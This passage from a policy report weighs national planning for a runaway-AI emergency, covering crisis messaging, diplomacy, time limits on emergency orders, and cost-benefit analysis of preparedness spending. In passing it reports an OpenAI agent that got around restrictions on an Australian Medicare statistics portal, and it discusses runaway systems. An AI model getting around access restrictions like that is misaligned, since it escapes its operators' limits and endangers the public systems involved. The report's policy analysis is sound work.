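The plan should name one person to speak for the government and include draft messages for the most likely emergencies. In the first hour, officials will probably know very little about the cause, but they can still say which services are down, what people should do, what the government doesn't know yet and when the next update will come. The drafts should also cover whether people should switch off their own devices, a question that divided players in RAND's exercises.

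Officials should resist the urge to name a culprit quickly, unless people need the information to protect themselves. A government that blames an AI system and then, days later, a foreign state will have trouble persuading anyone afterward. Chatham House recommends that allied governments investigate together and announce their findings jointly, because people are more likely to believe several countries than one. It also warns that contested accounts of the origins of COVID-19 fed political division and conspiracy theories.

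In June, Anthropic told the public about the withdrawal and called it a misunderstanding. The government could have issued a two-paragraph statement that evening telling users whether they were in danger, without revealing how to get around the safeguards.

### Which governments to call, and what to offer them

The first foreign calls should go to countries the system has already harmed, countries where it may be running, and any rival that might mistake the response for an attack. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal, but the company told the authorities only in September. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the timing and manner of the notice unacceptable, according to the *Beijing News*. If a company's own government hears first, the plan should require that government to tell the affected country within hours.

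Chatham House thinks large international meetings are too slow for an emergency, though they can establish a common vocabulary beforehand. It recommends private channels between decision-makers, like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Wasil and colleagues propose informal talks between experts from rival countries about which AI capabilities or uses should be off limits. These talks can take place even when their governments have little contact.

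Governments could also have draft agreements ready to offer. Chatham House gives the example of the 2016 Kigali Amendment, in which countries agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, chemicals used in refrigeration and air conditioning. An American-led draft had existed for years before there was enough political support, so negotiators could move relatively quickly once that support came. For an AI draft to work the same way, Chatham House says, countries need to settle its scope and main obligations in advance, leave parts they can adapt to the crisis, and rely on existing enforcement bodies.

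An AI draft might commit countries to share evidence about a runaway system within 24 hours and to preserve relevant records. It could also borrow the principle, from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Zhang and colleagues note that the code sets reporting deadlines of two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches.

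The example is encouraging, but it makes AI diplomacy look a little easier than it is. The Kigali negotiators were amending the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that had worked for decades, and AI has no comparable treaty. A draft can save months of argument over wording, but it doesn't create trust between rivals. Agreements between existing institutions may be easier. Chatham House suggests that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI without waiting for a new treaty.

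### How emergency measures end

Every order should expire on a fixed date unless someone renews it. The kill-switch bill doesn't require this. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to reply. The order would stay in force meanwhile, and if the Secretary didn't reply, the request would count as refused. The company could go to court, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling, so a mistaken order could last for months.

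Expiry dates on emergency powers aren't enough if the person who holds the powers can keep renewing them. Under American law, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president extends it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and every president since has extended it. Emergency regulations under Britain's stricter Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lapse after 30 days at most, and much sooner if Parliament doesn't approve them, although ministers can make new ones.

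A minister might be able to restrict an AI system for 48 hours, and a second official from another department could extend this to 14 days. Any longer restriction would need a judge's approval and fresh evidence. Some dangers will last longer than two weeks, but the government should then be able to show a judge that they still exist. The order should also list what the company has to fix. Otherwise officials can keep finding new reasons to extend the restriction, or lift it because of effective lobbying by the company.

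Judges should check whether the government is treating companies alike. Just Security notes speculation that the administration had singled out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. The government may have had a good reason to act against Anthropic alone, but if other companies' models could do the same things, as Anthropic claimed, withdrawing only two models did little for security. The government should have to test comparable models and either restrict those too or explain why they are safer.

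The emergency unit should write the first account of what happened while memories are fresh, but someone outside the unit should check it. China's guide calls for AI service providers to assess their own response once an emergency has passed. Governments should also assess theirs and publish as much of the assessment as they safely can, including how long each decision took and which orders turned out to be unnecessary.

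## Calculating whether the spending is justified

Plans, drills and engineers on standby cost money long before anyone needs them. Finance officials usually judge such spending by cost-benefit analysis, which compares what a programme would cost society with what society would gain, both expressed in money where possible. The main gain from a new road is shorter travel times, which engineers can estimate by counting cars. An AI emergency plan brings most of its gain only if there is an emergency, so the expected gain depends on a probability that nobody can measure. Officials can still calculate how high that probability would have to be for the plan to pay for itself.

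### The break-even probability

Let *C* be the cost of the programme, *L* the loss in a crisis, *f* the share of that loss that the programme would avoid, and *p* the probability of the crisis. If the crisis happens, the programme saves *f* × *L*. Its expected benefit is therefore *p* × *f* × *L*, and it breaks even when this equals the cost:

*p* × *f* × *L* = *C*, so *p* = *C* / (*f* × *L*)

Suppose a $1 billion programme would avoid 40% of the loss from a crisis that would otherwise cost $500 billion. It would save $200 billion in a crisis, so it breaks even if the probability of a crisis is 1/200, or 0.5%. This is almost the same threshold at which planning became better than waiting in the earlier loss table, and well below the range of 2% to 16% for a crisis caused by AGI. But if the programme would avoid only 1% of the loss, it would save $5 billion, and the break-even probability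 would rise to 20%, which is above the whole range.

The $500 billion covers damage and lost business but no deaths. To include deaths, governments use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount they assign to small reductions in many people's risk of dying that together would be expected to prevent one death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), with figures updated in March 2026, puts it at $14.2 million. A million deaths would add $14.2 trillion, bringing the total loss to $14.7 trillion. Avoiding 1% of that loss would save $147 billion, which lowers the break-even probability from 20% to about 0.7%.

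| Share of the loss avoided | Break-even probability, damage only | Break-even probability, with a million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 2% | 0.07% |
| 1% | 20% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | None, because the programme costs more than it could save | 7% |

The formula also works for prevention. In that case *f* is the share by which the programme cuts the chance of a crisis.

### The least known number

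Halving *f* raises the threshold as much as doubling the cost, but *f* is harder to estimate than the other inputs. Accountants can estimate the cost fairly well, and past blackouts and pandemics give some idea of the loss. Forecasters disagree about the probability, but the top of the earlier range is only eight times the bottom. No government has ever used a national plan against a runaway AI system, so *f* could be 40%, 1% or zero. If it is zero, the programme is a waste of money however likely or deadly the crisis is.

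Estimating *f* step by step usually gives a lower figure than estimating it all at once. Suppose a warning has a 50% chance of arriving in time, officials then have a 50% chance of acting quickly enough, and the shutdown they order has a 40% chance of working. If a successful shutdown prevents 40% of the loss, then *f* is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 4%. The break-even probability for damage alone is then 5%. Someone who estimates *f* at 40% may be considering only how much of the loss a successful shutdown would prevent.

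The share of harm that a plan avoids also varies between crises. A plan that works on a large commercial service may, like the kill-switch bill, do nothing about a model that anyone can download. This weakens the 0.7% figure most, because it assumes that the plan would prevent 1% of a million deaths, or 10,000. Evidence that the plan would restore bank payments faster gives no reason to expect that. It is better to calculate *p* × *f* × *L* separately for each kind of crisis and add up the results.

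The cost must be estimated just as carefully, because a plan can also do damage when there is no crisis. In the earlier example, a mistaken two-day withdrawal of a popular model cost $200 million. One such mistake would raise the programme's cost to $1.2 billion and the threshold from 5% to 6%. But if the programme's backup systems saved $600 million in storms and everyday cyberattacks, only $400 million of the original $1 billion would have to be justified by the programme's value in an AI crisis, and the threshold would fall from 5% to 2%.

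### What the value of a statistical life measures

Economists work out the $14.2 million figure mainly from small risks, for example by comparing wages in safer and more dangerous jobs. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The figure is therefore not what anyone would pay to avoid certain death.

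This suits many AI plans better than the size of the disaster might suggest. At the 0.7% threshold, the programme prevents 68 expected deaths (0.68% of 10,000), which cuts the average American's chance of dying by about 1 in 5 million. That reduction is worth about $2.84 per person at the official rate, and the programme costs about $2.94 per person. Avoided damage makes up the difference. For comparison, OECD's *The Economic Case for Pandemic Preparedness and Response* recommends spending almost $6 per person a year on pandemics.

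The method fails when a programme would greatly change each person's risk. At $142 for each 1-in-100,000 reduction in risk, removing a 50% chance of death would be worth $7.1 million, which hardly anyone has. Valuing the lives of all 340 million Americans at $14.2 million each gives about $4,800 trillion, or roughly 150 times what the country produces in a year. People can't pay more than they own, and the more of their income they give up, the harder it is to give up another dollar. Multiplying the official value by the whole population therefore doesn't measure what a nation could or would pay to survive.

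HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, the British government's manual for judging spending proposals, limits its version of the value to small changes in risk and says it is not meant for emergencies or rescues. Even for small risks, the number depends on disputed choices. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites experts who objected when the US consumer safety agency proposed to double the value for children.

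Analysts also risk counting the same loss twice. The value of a statistical life already reflects some of what people expect to earn and enjoy, so one who adds a million deaths to the estimate should subtract the victims' lost earnings from the $500 billion.

### Posner's price for extinction

Richard Posner, then a US federal judge, applied cost-benefit analysis to human extinction in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He priced extinction at a deliberately low $600 trillion, or about $100,000 for each of the roughly six billion people then alive. One of his examples was a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York, which a few people feared might create a kind of matter that would destroy the Earth. If the chance of this was 1 in 10 million a year, the expected cost was $60 million a year, enough to matter in deciding whether the research was worthwhile.

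This result depends on the probability of 1 in 10 million, which was an assumption, and no experiment could have shown whether that or 1 in 10 billion was right. At 1 in 10 billion, the expected cost is $60,000 a year, and nobody would cancel a major experiment over that amount.

Posner also ran the calculation in reverse, which is more useful. He divided what a government spends on a danger by the loss that danger could cause, to find the probability that the spending implies. A government that spends $10 million a year preparing for a $14.7 trillion AI crisis is acting as though the yearly chance were about 1 in 1.5 million. If officials think the chance is 1 in 100, they need to explain why they spend so little.

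Low spending may have a good explanation, though. The calculation assumes that spending would remove the whole danger. If it would avoid only 1% of the loss, the implied chance of disaster rises to about 1 in 15,000. And a government that sees no useful way to spend more will spend little even if it is very worried.

### The dismal theorem

Multiplying a probability by a loss treats losing $500 billion as exactly 500 times as bad as losing $1 billion. This approximation is close enough when the loss is a small part of a nation's income. As a loss approaches everything people have, economists usually assume that each further dollar lost does more harm. Under one common version of this assumption, losing 90% of income is 9 times as bad as losing half, losing 99% is 99 times as bad, and losing 99.9% is 999 times as bad.

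In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman showed that the expected harm from catastrophe can be infinite if the probability of worse losses falls too slowly. Suppose a 99% loss is a fifth as likely as a 90% loss, a 99.9% loss is a fifth as likely as that, and so on. Each loss is about ten times as bad as the one before, so it adds about twice as much expected harm, and the total grows without limit. A society that took this result literally would give up almost everything it had to reduce the risk.

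Weitzman, writing about climate change, called this the dismal theorem. He argued that such "fat-tailed" probabilities arise when people have little data, because if you have seen a system behave for only a short time, you can't rule out that it is far more variable than it looks. The same argument could apply to advanced AI.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions, including that harm grows without limit as income approaches zero. Yet people accept small risks of death every day to save time or money, so they evidently don't treat death as infinitely bad. The theorem's logic would also require unlimited spending on asteroids and every other conceivable cause of extinction, as in Pascal's mugging. Robert Pindyck added in 2011 that putting any limit on the worst harm makes the answer finite, and fat tails then don't necessarily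 justify more spending than thin ones.

Weitzman accepted that a practical calculation needs a limit, but pointed out that the answer then depends heavily on where you put it. The critics are right that the theorem can't be used to set a budget. It is still a good warning against leaving out the worst 1% of outcomes because they are unlikely, since they may account for most of the expected harm.

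### Several catastrophes at once

A finance ministry also hears from people worried about pandemics, earthquakes and nuclear terrorism. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that when the programmes to prevent such disasters are large, it can be wrong to fund every one whose benefit exceeds its cost.

Averting a catastrophe costs some share of everyone's consumption. After paying for one programme people are poorer, so the next sacrifice hurts more. Meanwhile, the benefit of each further programme shrinks in proportion to what society has already gained from the others. In Martin and Pindyck's model, the benefits of averting different catastrophes add together, while the costs multiply. With a moderate aversion to risk, the best set of catastrophes to avert is the one with the highest value of:

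(1 + the sum of all the *B*s) ÷ (the product of all the (1 + *K*)s)

Here *B* is *w*/(1 − *w*), where *w* is the largest share of consumption that people would give up to avert that catastrophe alone. *K* is *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is the share of consumption that averting it would cost.

Suppose there are seven catastrophes. People would give up 15% of consumption to avert any one of them, and averting each one costs 10%. Each is worth averting on its own. But the formula gives 1.06 for averting one, 1.12 for four, 1.11 for five and 1.07 for all seven, so the government should avert only four.

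These costs are hypothetical and very large. Martin and Pindyck also apply their rule to seven real threats, which Mapping Ignorance's *Which catastrophes should be averted?* lists as a virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. Which of these to avert depends in a complicated way on how much people dislike risk and how patient they are, and economists disagree about both.

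A $1 billion AI plan would cost about 0.003% of America's annual output, so it would barely affect whether the country could also afford a pandemic programme. Proposals costing several percent of national income would affect what the country could afford to spend on other risks, so their advocates can't justify them by looking at AI alone.

### What people alive today would pay

Some of the largest estimates of the harm from extinction count all the people who might otherwise live in the future. Longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions, gives these people great importance. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that a democratic government can't base its policy on longtermism, because it would have to demand extreme sacrifices from the present generation for tiny reductions in the risk.

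They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending far more on preventing catastrophes than governments do. They consider a package of American measures that would cost up to $400 billion over a decade and reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Among 340 million Americans, that would prevent an expected 340,000 deaths, at a cost of about $1.2 million each. At the current official value of $14.2 million per life, the benefit is about $4.8 trillion, or 12 times the cost, before counting people in other countries or future generations.

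Shulman and Thornley would also count what citizens are willing to pay out of concern for future generations, much as people pay to protect forests they will never visit. This would justify some further measures without requiring anyone to accept longtermism.

Each American's risk falls by only 1 in 1,000 in this example, so the value of a statistical life is a reasonable guide. The argument is persuasive about how much safety is worth, but it doesn't show that $400 billion would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points, and nobody has measured the reduction. If the package reduced the risk by 0.01 points, each death avoided would cost nearly $12 million and the package would only just be worthwhile. If it reduced the risk by 0.005 points, the country should spend the money on something else.

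*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), the most direct attempt to answer the question for AI, has the same problem. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US output per person. If the risk is spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 per person per year, or somewhat more than 5% of output.

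Jones says that spending 5% of output a year could be justified, depending on how effective the spending is. People would pay that much to remove the whole 1% risk. If 20 years of spending removed only a tenth of that risk, they should pay at most about 0.5% of output a year.

A 1% risk is also large enough to make the value of a statistical life a less reliable measure, so Jones also builds a model in which people give up consumption now to improve their chance of surviving. In most of the cases he considers, the model supports spending at least 1% of output a year on AI risk, even if future generations are given no value. For the United States, 1% of output is about $300 billion a year, 300 times the cost of the programme in the worked example.

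Jones's comparison with COVID-19 is less convincing. The United States gave up about 4% of its output when faced with a death risk of roughly 0.3%, which suggests that people will make large sacrifices to avoid a danger that experts consider smaller than the one from AI. But much of the lost output came from frightened people staying at home, and they could see the danger in their local hospital. The loss was also about $2,600 per person, which even if it had removed the entire risk would have been less than $0.9 million per death avoided, far below the $10 million in Jones's calculation. The country's ability to bear a large cost in the pandemic therefore doesn't show that people would pay 5% of output every year for a danger they can't see.

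Jones makes a strong case that present spending is too low if the risk is 1%, but he doesn't identify $300 billion worth of measures that would work. A government that agreed with him would do best to increase spending in stages, starting with research into what reduces the risk.

### Discounting

Programmes cost money now, but their benefits may come years later. Analysts account for the delay by discounting, which reduces a future benefit by a fixed percentage for each year until it arrives. At a discount rate of *r*, a benefit of *X* in *t* years is worth *X*/(1 + *r*)^*t* today.

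The choice of discount rate makes only a modest difference to most AI plans, because the crises they address may come soon. If the crisis would come in exactly ten years, the break-even threshold of 0.5% for the programme above rises to about 0.6% at a discount rate of 1.5%, 0.7% at 3%, and 1% at 7%. By comparison, changing *f* from 40% to 1% raised the threshold to 20%. Discounting matters much more for people who count benefits to future generations. A benefit of $1 million a century from now is worth about $52,000 today at 3%, but only about $1,150 at 7%.

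The British government has just cut its discount rate from 3.5% to 3%, after an independent review by the economists Mark Freeman and Ben Groom (University of York, 2026). The old rate had three parts: 0.5% because people are impatient, 2% because people in future will probably be richer, and 1% for catastrophic and other unpredictable risks.

Because the discount rate includes the risk of catastrophe, it rises as catastrophe becomes more likely, and a programme's future benefits count for less. This makes sense for a road, which is no use if nobody is left to drive on it, but it makes little sense for a programme meant to prevent the catastrophe.

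In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommend keeping the extra 1% for most projects, but on the new grounds that most public projects pay off best when the economy is already doing well. For "social insurance" projects, which pay off when society is in serious trouble, they recommend replacing the extra 1% with a reduction of 0.5%, which would give those projects a discount rate of 1.5%. Their examples are pandemic preparedness and measures against the largest terrorist attacks.

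An AI emergency plan looks like a good candidate for the lower discount rate applied to social insurance, which is most valuable when people are poorer. *Shaping the future under uncertainty* (2026), a response from the UK's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA), also counts protecting critical infrastructure as social insurance. But AI might make the country much richer before it causes a crisis, and a modest crisis during a boom would not leave people poorer than they are today. The lower rate therefore suits a plan for severe disasters better than one for brief outages.

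Under Freeman and Groom's proposal, a department would have to persuade the Treasury that its project qualifies. The government accepted 15 of their 23 recommendations in full and five in part, so officials should confirm that the 1.5% rate is available before using it. The rate makes a small enough difference that a plan which depends on it is probably weak.

### What official rules say about extreme risks

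British rules can accommodate this kind of programme. The Green Book instructs officials to calculate "switching values", meaning how far an assumption would have to change before a proposal stopped being good value. The break-even probability is one example. When officials can't price a benefit, they can work out how much it would have to be worth to justify the spending and explain whether that is likely.

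HM Treasury also tells officials to consider tail risks in proportion to the proposal, and warns that the usual ranges often miss them. For example, a range that covers 90% of outcomes leaves out a crisis with a 4% chance. Officials must not reject a proposal just because its measured benefits are lower than its costs, since it may have important benefits that nobody can price. National security is usually one of these. For defence, officials typically compare the costs of different ways to reach the same goal, without putting a value on the goal.

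Two other rules make AI planning harder to justify. Officials must adjust for optimism bias by raising their cost estimates and lowering their benefit estimates, which for an untested plan should mean a much lower *f*. The standard appraisal period for most proposals is ten years, so officials would need the Treasury's agreement to count most of the benefits of a programme aimed at a crisis in the 2040s.

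American rules for cost-benefit analysis depend on whether the government is regulating or spending. Circular A-4, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), covers regulation. The 2003 version recommends break-even analysis when an agency can't put a value on an important benefit. The Department of Homeland Security has used it to calculate how many attacks a counter-terrorism rule would have to prevent to be worth its cost.

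OMB revised Circular A-4 in 2023 and set a default discount rate of 2%, up from 1.7% in the draft, according to Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The Trump administration then returned to the 2003 version, which uses rates of 3% and 7%. In September 2025, the Environmental Protection Agency told staff to use those two rates in a tool for valuing cleaner air, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*.

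Circular A-94 covers federal spending. Robinson, in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, finds it curious that OMB had not also withdrawn the 2023 version of A-94, given how similar the two revisions were. An AI emergency unit and the rules it enforces could therefore face different tests. Officials can also easily use the wrong discount rate. The new rates OMB (2026) published in March are for questions such as whether to lease or buy a building, and don't apply to cost-benefit analysis of public investment.

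### The case against calculating at all

A sceptic could accept this arithmetic and still think it does more harm than good. The probability is a guess, the loss comes from an invented scenario, and *f* is an estimate of how well an untested plan would work against an AI system that doesn't exist yet. Multiplying these three guesses adds no knowledge, and ministers remember the resulting number long after they forget the assumptions. Pindyck made this complaint about climate models in 2013, arguing that they create an illusion of knowledge and precision. The Green Book also warns that estimating the probabilities of different scenarios can introduce "spurious accuracy".

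The sceptic can add that using a threshold doesn't prevent this, because an advocate can lower the break-even probability by assuming more deaths. For example, the 0.02% threshold in the table above makes the programme look like a bargain only on the assumption that it would save 400,000 of a million lives.

Advocates can reply that a decision made without calculation still rests on guesses. A minister who rejects the programme without any figures has still judged that the crisis is too unlikely, the loss too small or the plan too weak, and nobody can tell which. A threshold at least shows people what they would have to believe to support the programme. In the last example, a critic can see that the claim depends on saving 400,000 lives and ask how the plan would do it.

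Sensitivity tests, which change one assumption at a time, can also show which assumptions are most worth investigating. If the chance of crisis is 4% and only damage is counted, the $1 billion programme has an expected net benefit of $7 billion when *f* is 40% and an expected net loss of $0.8 billion when *f* is 1%. A government that thinks the two values equally likely would expect to gain $3.1 billion by funding the programme at once. If it could first find out which value was true, and drop the programme if *f* was 1%, it would expect to gain $3.5 billion, so the information is worth $400 million.

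No rehearsal could determine *f* that reliably, but even a rough test would be worth far more than the few million dollars a series of exercises might cost. This conclusion holds for a wide range of guesses, and officials would probably have missed it without the calculation.

The sceptics are right to distrust single estimates, especially those that depend on the monetary value assigned to extinction. No finance ministry should approve $300 billion because of a model's output. The sceptics' objection is weaker when officials use a threshold to judge a cheap programme, provided they publish their assumptions and the result doesn't depend on the most speculative ones.

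### An honest budget submission

A budget submission for AI contingency planning should fit on a few pages and include:

- what the money would buy, with the cost of upkeep, drills and mistaken shutdowns
- the benefits if no AI crisis ever comes
- each crisis the plan is meant for, with the likely loss, the share the plan would avoid and the reasons for thinking so
- the crises in which the plan would probably be useless
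- the break-even probability, with and without deaths, beside the range of current forecasts
- the assumption that would change the recommendation most easily, and what it would cost to test it
- what the same money could do about pandemics, floods or ordinary cyberattacks

It should leave out extinction and future generations, or put them on a separate line. Someone who didn't write the plan should estimate *f*.

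For the $1 billion programme, the department could state that the plan would avoid perhaps 4% of a $500 billion loss, which would justify the cost if the chance of a crisis were above 5%. Forecasts of that chance run from 2% to 16%, so the case is close on damage alone. Counting deaths would make it much stronger, but only if the plan would save lives, and the department has no evidence yet that it would. The department could therefore ask for $50 million to write the plan and rehearse it several times. It could then request the other $950 million only if the rehearsals suggest that the plan would avoid at least 5% of the loss, which is enough to justify the programme's cost if the chance of a crisis is 4%.

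## Winning and keeping a budget for events that may never happen

A department that wins $50 million to write and rehearse an AI plan will have to defend the money every year, usually without being able to show results. If the chance of a crisis is 4%, even a well-justified plan has a 96% chance of never facing one. A finance minister can cite the money saved by cutting the plan, but nobody can identify the damage the plan might have prevented. Governments also spend little on preparing for floods and storms, even though these happen every year, and political scientists disagree about whether voters are to blame.

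### Do voters reward preparation?

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares federal disaster spending with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in more than 3,000 US counties. It separates relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences and firefighter training. It then tests whether the president's party did better in counties where either kind of spending had risen, allowing for storm damage, the party's previous vote there and national swings.

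Disaster relief won votes for the president's party, but only when it went directly to individuals. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the party about 0.77 percentage points in a county, at a cost of roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, even when the government started and finished a project within one presidential term. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, a ratio of about 16 to 1.

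Neglecting disaster preparedness looks like a bad bargain for the public. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles cost about $6.7 million and reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so this saved about $49.4 million, or $7.37 per dollar spent. Flood defences keep working for years, and Healy and Malhotra estimate the total return at about $15 per dollar, after discounting later savings and allowing for wear.

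Advocates of AI planning shouldn't use the $15 estimate to make their case. The $7.37 estimate has a wide 95% range, from roughly $1.60 to $13. More importantly, Healy and Malhotra found no measurable reduction in damage from spending meant to improve the emergency response, such as training, and an AI response plan is more like that training than like a flood wall. Healy and Malhotra counted only damage to property and crops, so the training may still have saved lives.

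Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that voters do care about prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and found that 69% would put prevention ahead of relief and 20% would do the opposite. Most Republicans and most people with little trust in government also put prevention first. The respondents then judged an imaginary governor seeking re-election. A governor who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention gained 3.3 times as much support as one who had done the same for relief.

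People can easily favour prevention in a survey without voting for it, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found 11 referendums between 1990 and 2022 that state legislatures had called solely on disaster preparedness. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all referendums called by state legislatures over a similar period. Voters clearly don't reject this spending automatically, though with only 11 cases, one more defeat would have lowered the approval rate to 73%.

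Both findings can be right. Survey respondents and referendum voters have just been told about the spending, whereas few people in an ordinary election know whether the president paid for a levee. Politicians may also misjudge the public. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, reports that legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one. Nicholas Short, who co-wrote the 2024 study, thinks officials should feel emboldened to spend more on prevention, according to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026).

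A minister with an AI plan should therefore talk about it, and describe it in terms of hospitals and bank payments. The evidence applies only partly to AI, because the surveys asked about weather and disease, which everyone knows are real. Even for those risks, support for more prevention spending fell by 6.6 points between 2021 and 2023, as memories of the pandemic faded.

### Neglecting rare risks, and panicking about them

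In their 2017 book *The Ostrich Paradox*, Robert Meyer and Howard Kunreuther describe six psychological habits that lead people to underprepare for disasters: they think too little about the future, forget past disasters quickly, assume that they will be spared, stick with what they are already doing, attend to only part of the information, and copy their neighbours. Homeowners often buy flood insurance after a flood and cancel it after a few years without another, as if it had been a bad investment.

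One of their remedies is to describe the risk over a longer period. People tend to ignore a 1% yearly chance of a flood, but they take it more seriously when it is described as a 22% chance of at least one flood in 25 years (1 − 0.99²⁵). A budget submission for AI can do the same, provided it gives both figures. The longer period makes any risk sound worse, and nobody has reason to think the yearly risk from AI will stay constant for 25 years.

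Cass Sunstein described the opposite mistake in his 2002 article *Probability Neglect*. When an outcome is frightening enough, people think about how bad it would be and almost stop caring how likely it is. Sunstein cites an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee in which the typical participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. The typical participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock, but only $10 to avoid a 99% chance.

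The same country can make both mistakes within a few years. Healy and Malhotra's figures show US spending on preparing for natural disasters falling from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 before the 2004 one, as priorities shifted towards terrorism. If the total includes firefighter grants, most of which were for terrorism, it instead rose to $3.55. AI planners could be short of money until the first serious incident and then have more than they can sensibly spend. They should keep a list of costed measures ready, because otherwise the money will go to whichever proposals ministers already have.

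Advocates who frighten people into paying may secure a budget for a year or two. But fear fades, and a programme that depends on it will probably lose its funding just as its staff become competent.

### When success looks like waste

If preparation works, the disaster doesn't happen or does little harm, and people conclude that the preparation was unnecessary. This is known as the preparedness paradox. It makes good programmes hard to defend, and it also lets the head of a useless agency claim that the absence of disasters proves the agency works.

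Such a programme should be judged by what its backers knew, and could have found out, when they decided, because the outcome doesn't reliably show whether the decision was sound. Three expensive precautions, against swine flu, computer failures and pandemic influenza, show how hard it can be to tell a sound decision from a careless one.

#### Swine flu, 1976

Early in 1976 a new swine influenza virus infected up to 230 soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one. Experts thought the virus might resemble the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. Vaccine makers needed months to produce enough doses, so President Gerald Ford had to decide in March, before anyone knew whether the virus would spread. He asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country.

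Vaccination began in October and reached about 45 million people, but the pandemic never came. In December the government stopped the programme after some of those vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis. Researchers later estimated the extra risk at about 1 in 100,000, or roughly 450 cases, and around 30 people died.

A planner who knew about the side effect could still have defended the programme, even if a pandemic was fairly unlikely. Suppose a pandemic like that of 1957 would have killed 100,000 Americans, and the vaccine would have prevented 70% of deaths among the fifth of the population who received it. Vaccination would then have saved about 14,000 lives if the pandemic came. At a pandemic probability of about 0.2%, the expected number of lives saved would have equalled the 30 deaths from the side effect. This calculation leaves out the money spent and the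 cases of paralysis.

Ordering the vaccine in March was therefore a good decision. Starting to inject people in October is harder to defend, because by then the southern hemisphere had gone through its winter without an outbreak. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the affair for the US health department in 1978, criticised officials for treating the manufacture and use of the vaccine as a single decision and for not planning when to reconsider. The government could have stored the doses and waited for a second outbreak. Officials replied that influenza might spread faster than clinics could vaccinate, a serious argument in March that grew weaker each month.

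#### The year 2000 repairs

Many old computer programs stored years as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. The US Commerce Department estimated that American government and business would spend about $100 billion on the problem. January 1, 2000, passed with only minor failures, and many people decided that the problem had been a hoax.

The Year 2000 computer problem was real. Engineers could set a computer's clock forward and watch it fail, which is far better evidence than anyone has about a future AI crisis. They also missed some faults, and one caused a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women for months. The laboratory wrongly told more than 150 of them that they had a low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

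The economist John Quiggin pointed out in 2005 that countries that had done much less to prepare for Y2K, such as Italy and Russia, also had few serious problems. This is a better argument for critics of the spending than the quiet New Year. Those countries depended less on computers, and they benefited from repairs that American and other suppliers made to software sold worldwide. Even so, the comparison suggests that some of the $100 billion was unnecessary, and that organisations could have fixed many minor systems after they failed. Spending heavily on banks, power stations and air traffic control was a good decision, but checking every office machine to the same standard probably wasn't. Managers could have known that in 1998, because they knew which machines would do little harm if they failed.

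#### Britain's antiviral stockpile

From 2006 the British government bought enough influenza drugs for much of the population. By 2013 it had spent about £424 million on Tamiflu and £136 million on Relenza, about £9 per person in total. It wrote off £74 million of the Tamiflu, much of it because the health service hadn't kept proper records of how it was stored.

In 2014 the Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical evidence, concluded that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to 6.3 and found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital. Other researchers disagreed. An observational study of about 29,000 hospital patients from the 2009 pandemic found that the odds of death were about a fifth lower among those who had received this type of drug. Roche, which makes Tamiflu, helped fund that study, and patients who received the drug may have differed in other ways from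 those who didn't.

A first order of Tamiflu made sense when the purchases began, because bird flu had killed about half of the people known to have caught it, a vaccine would have taken months to make, and few other drugs were available. But most of the Tamiflu trials were unpublished, and a government spending hundreds of millions could have insisted on seeing them before it ordered more. Asking would have taken little effort, and the answer could have changed the size of the stockpile. AI planners will face the same choice when a company offers them a system for detecting rogue agents and a summary of its own test results.

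### Ways to protect the money

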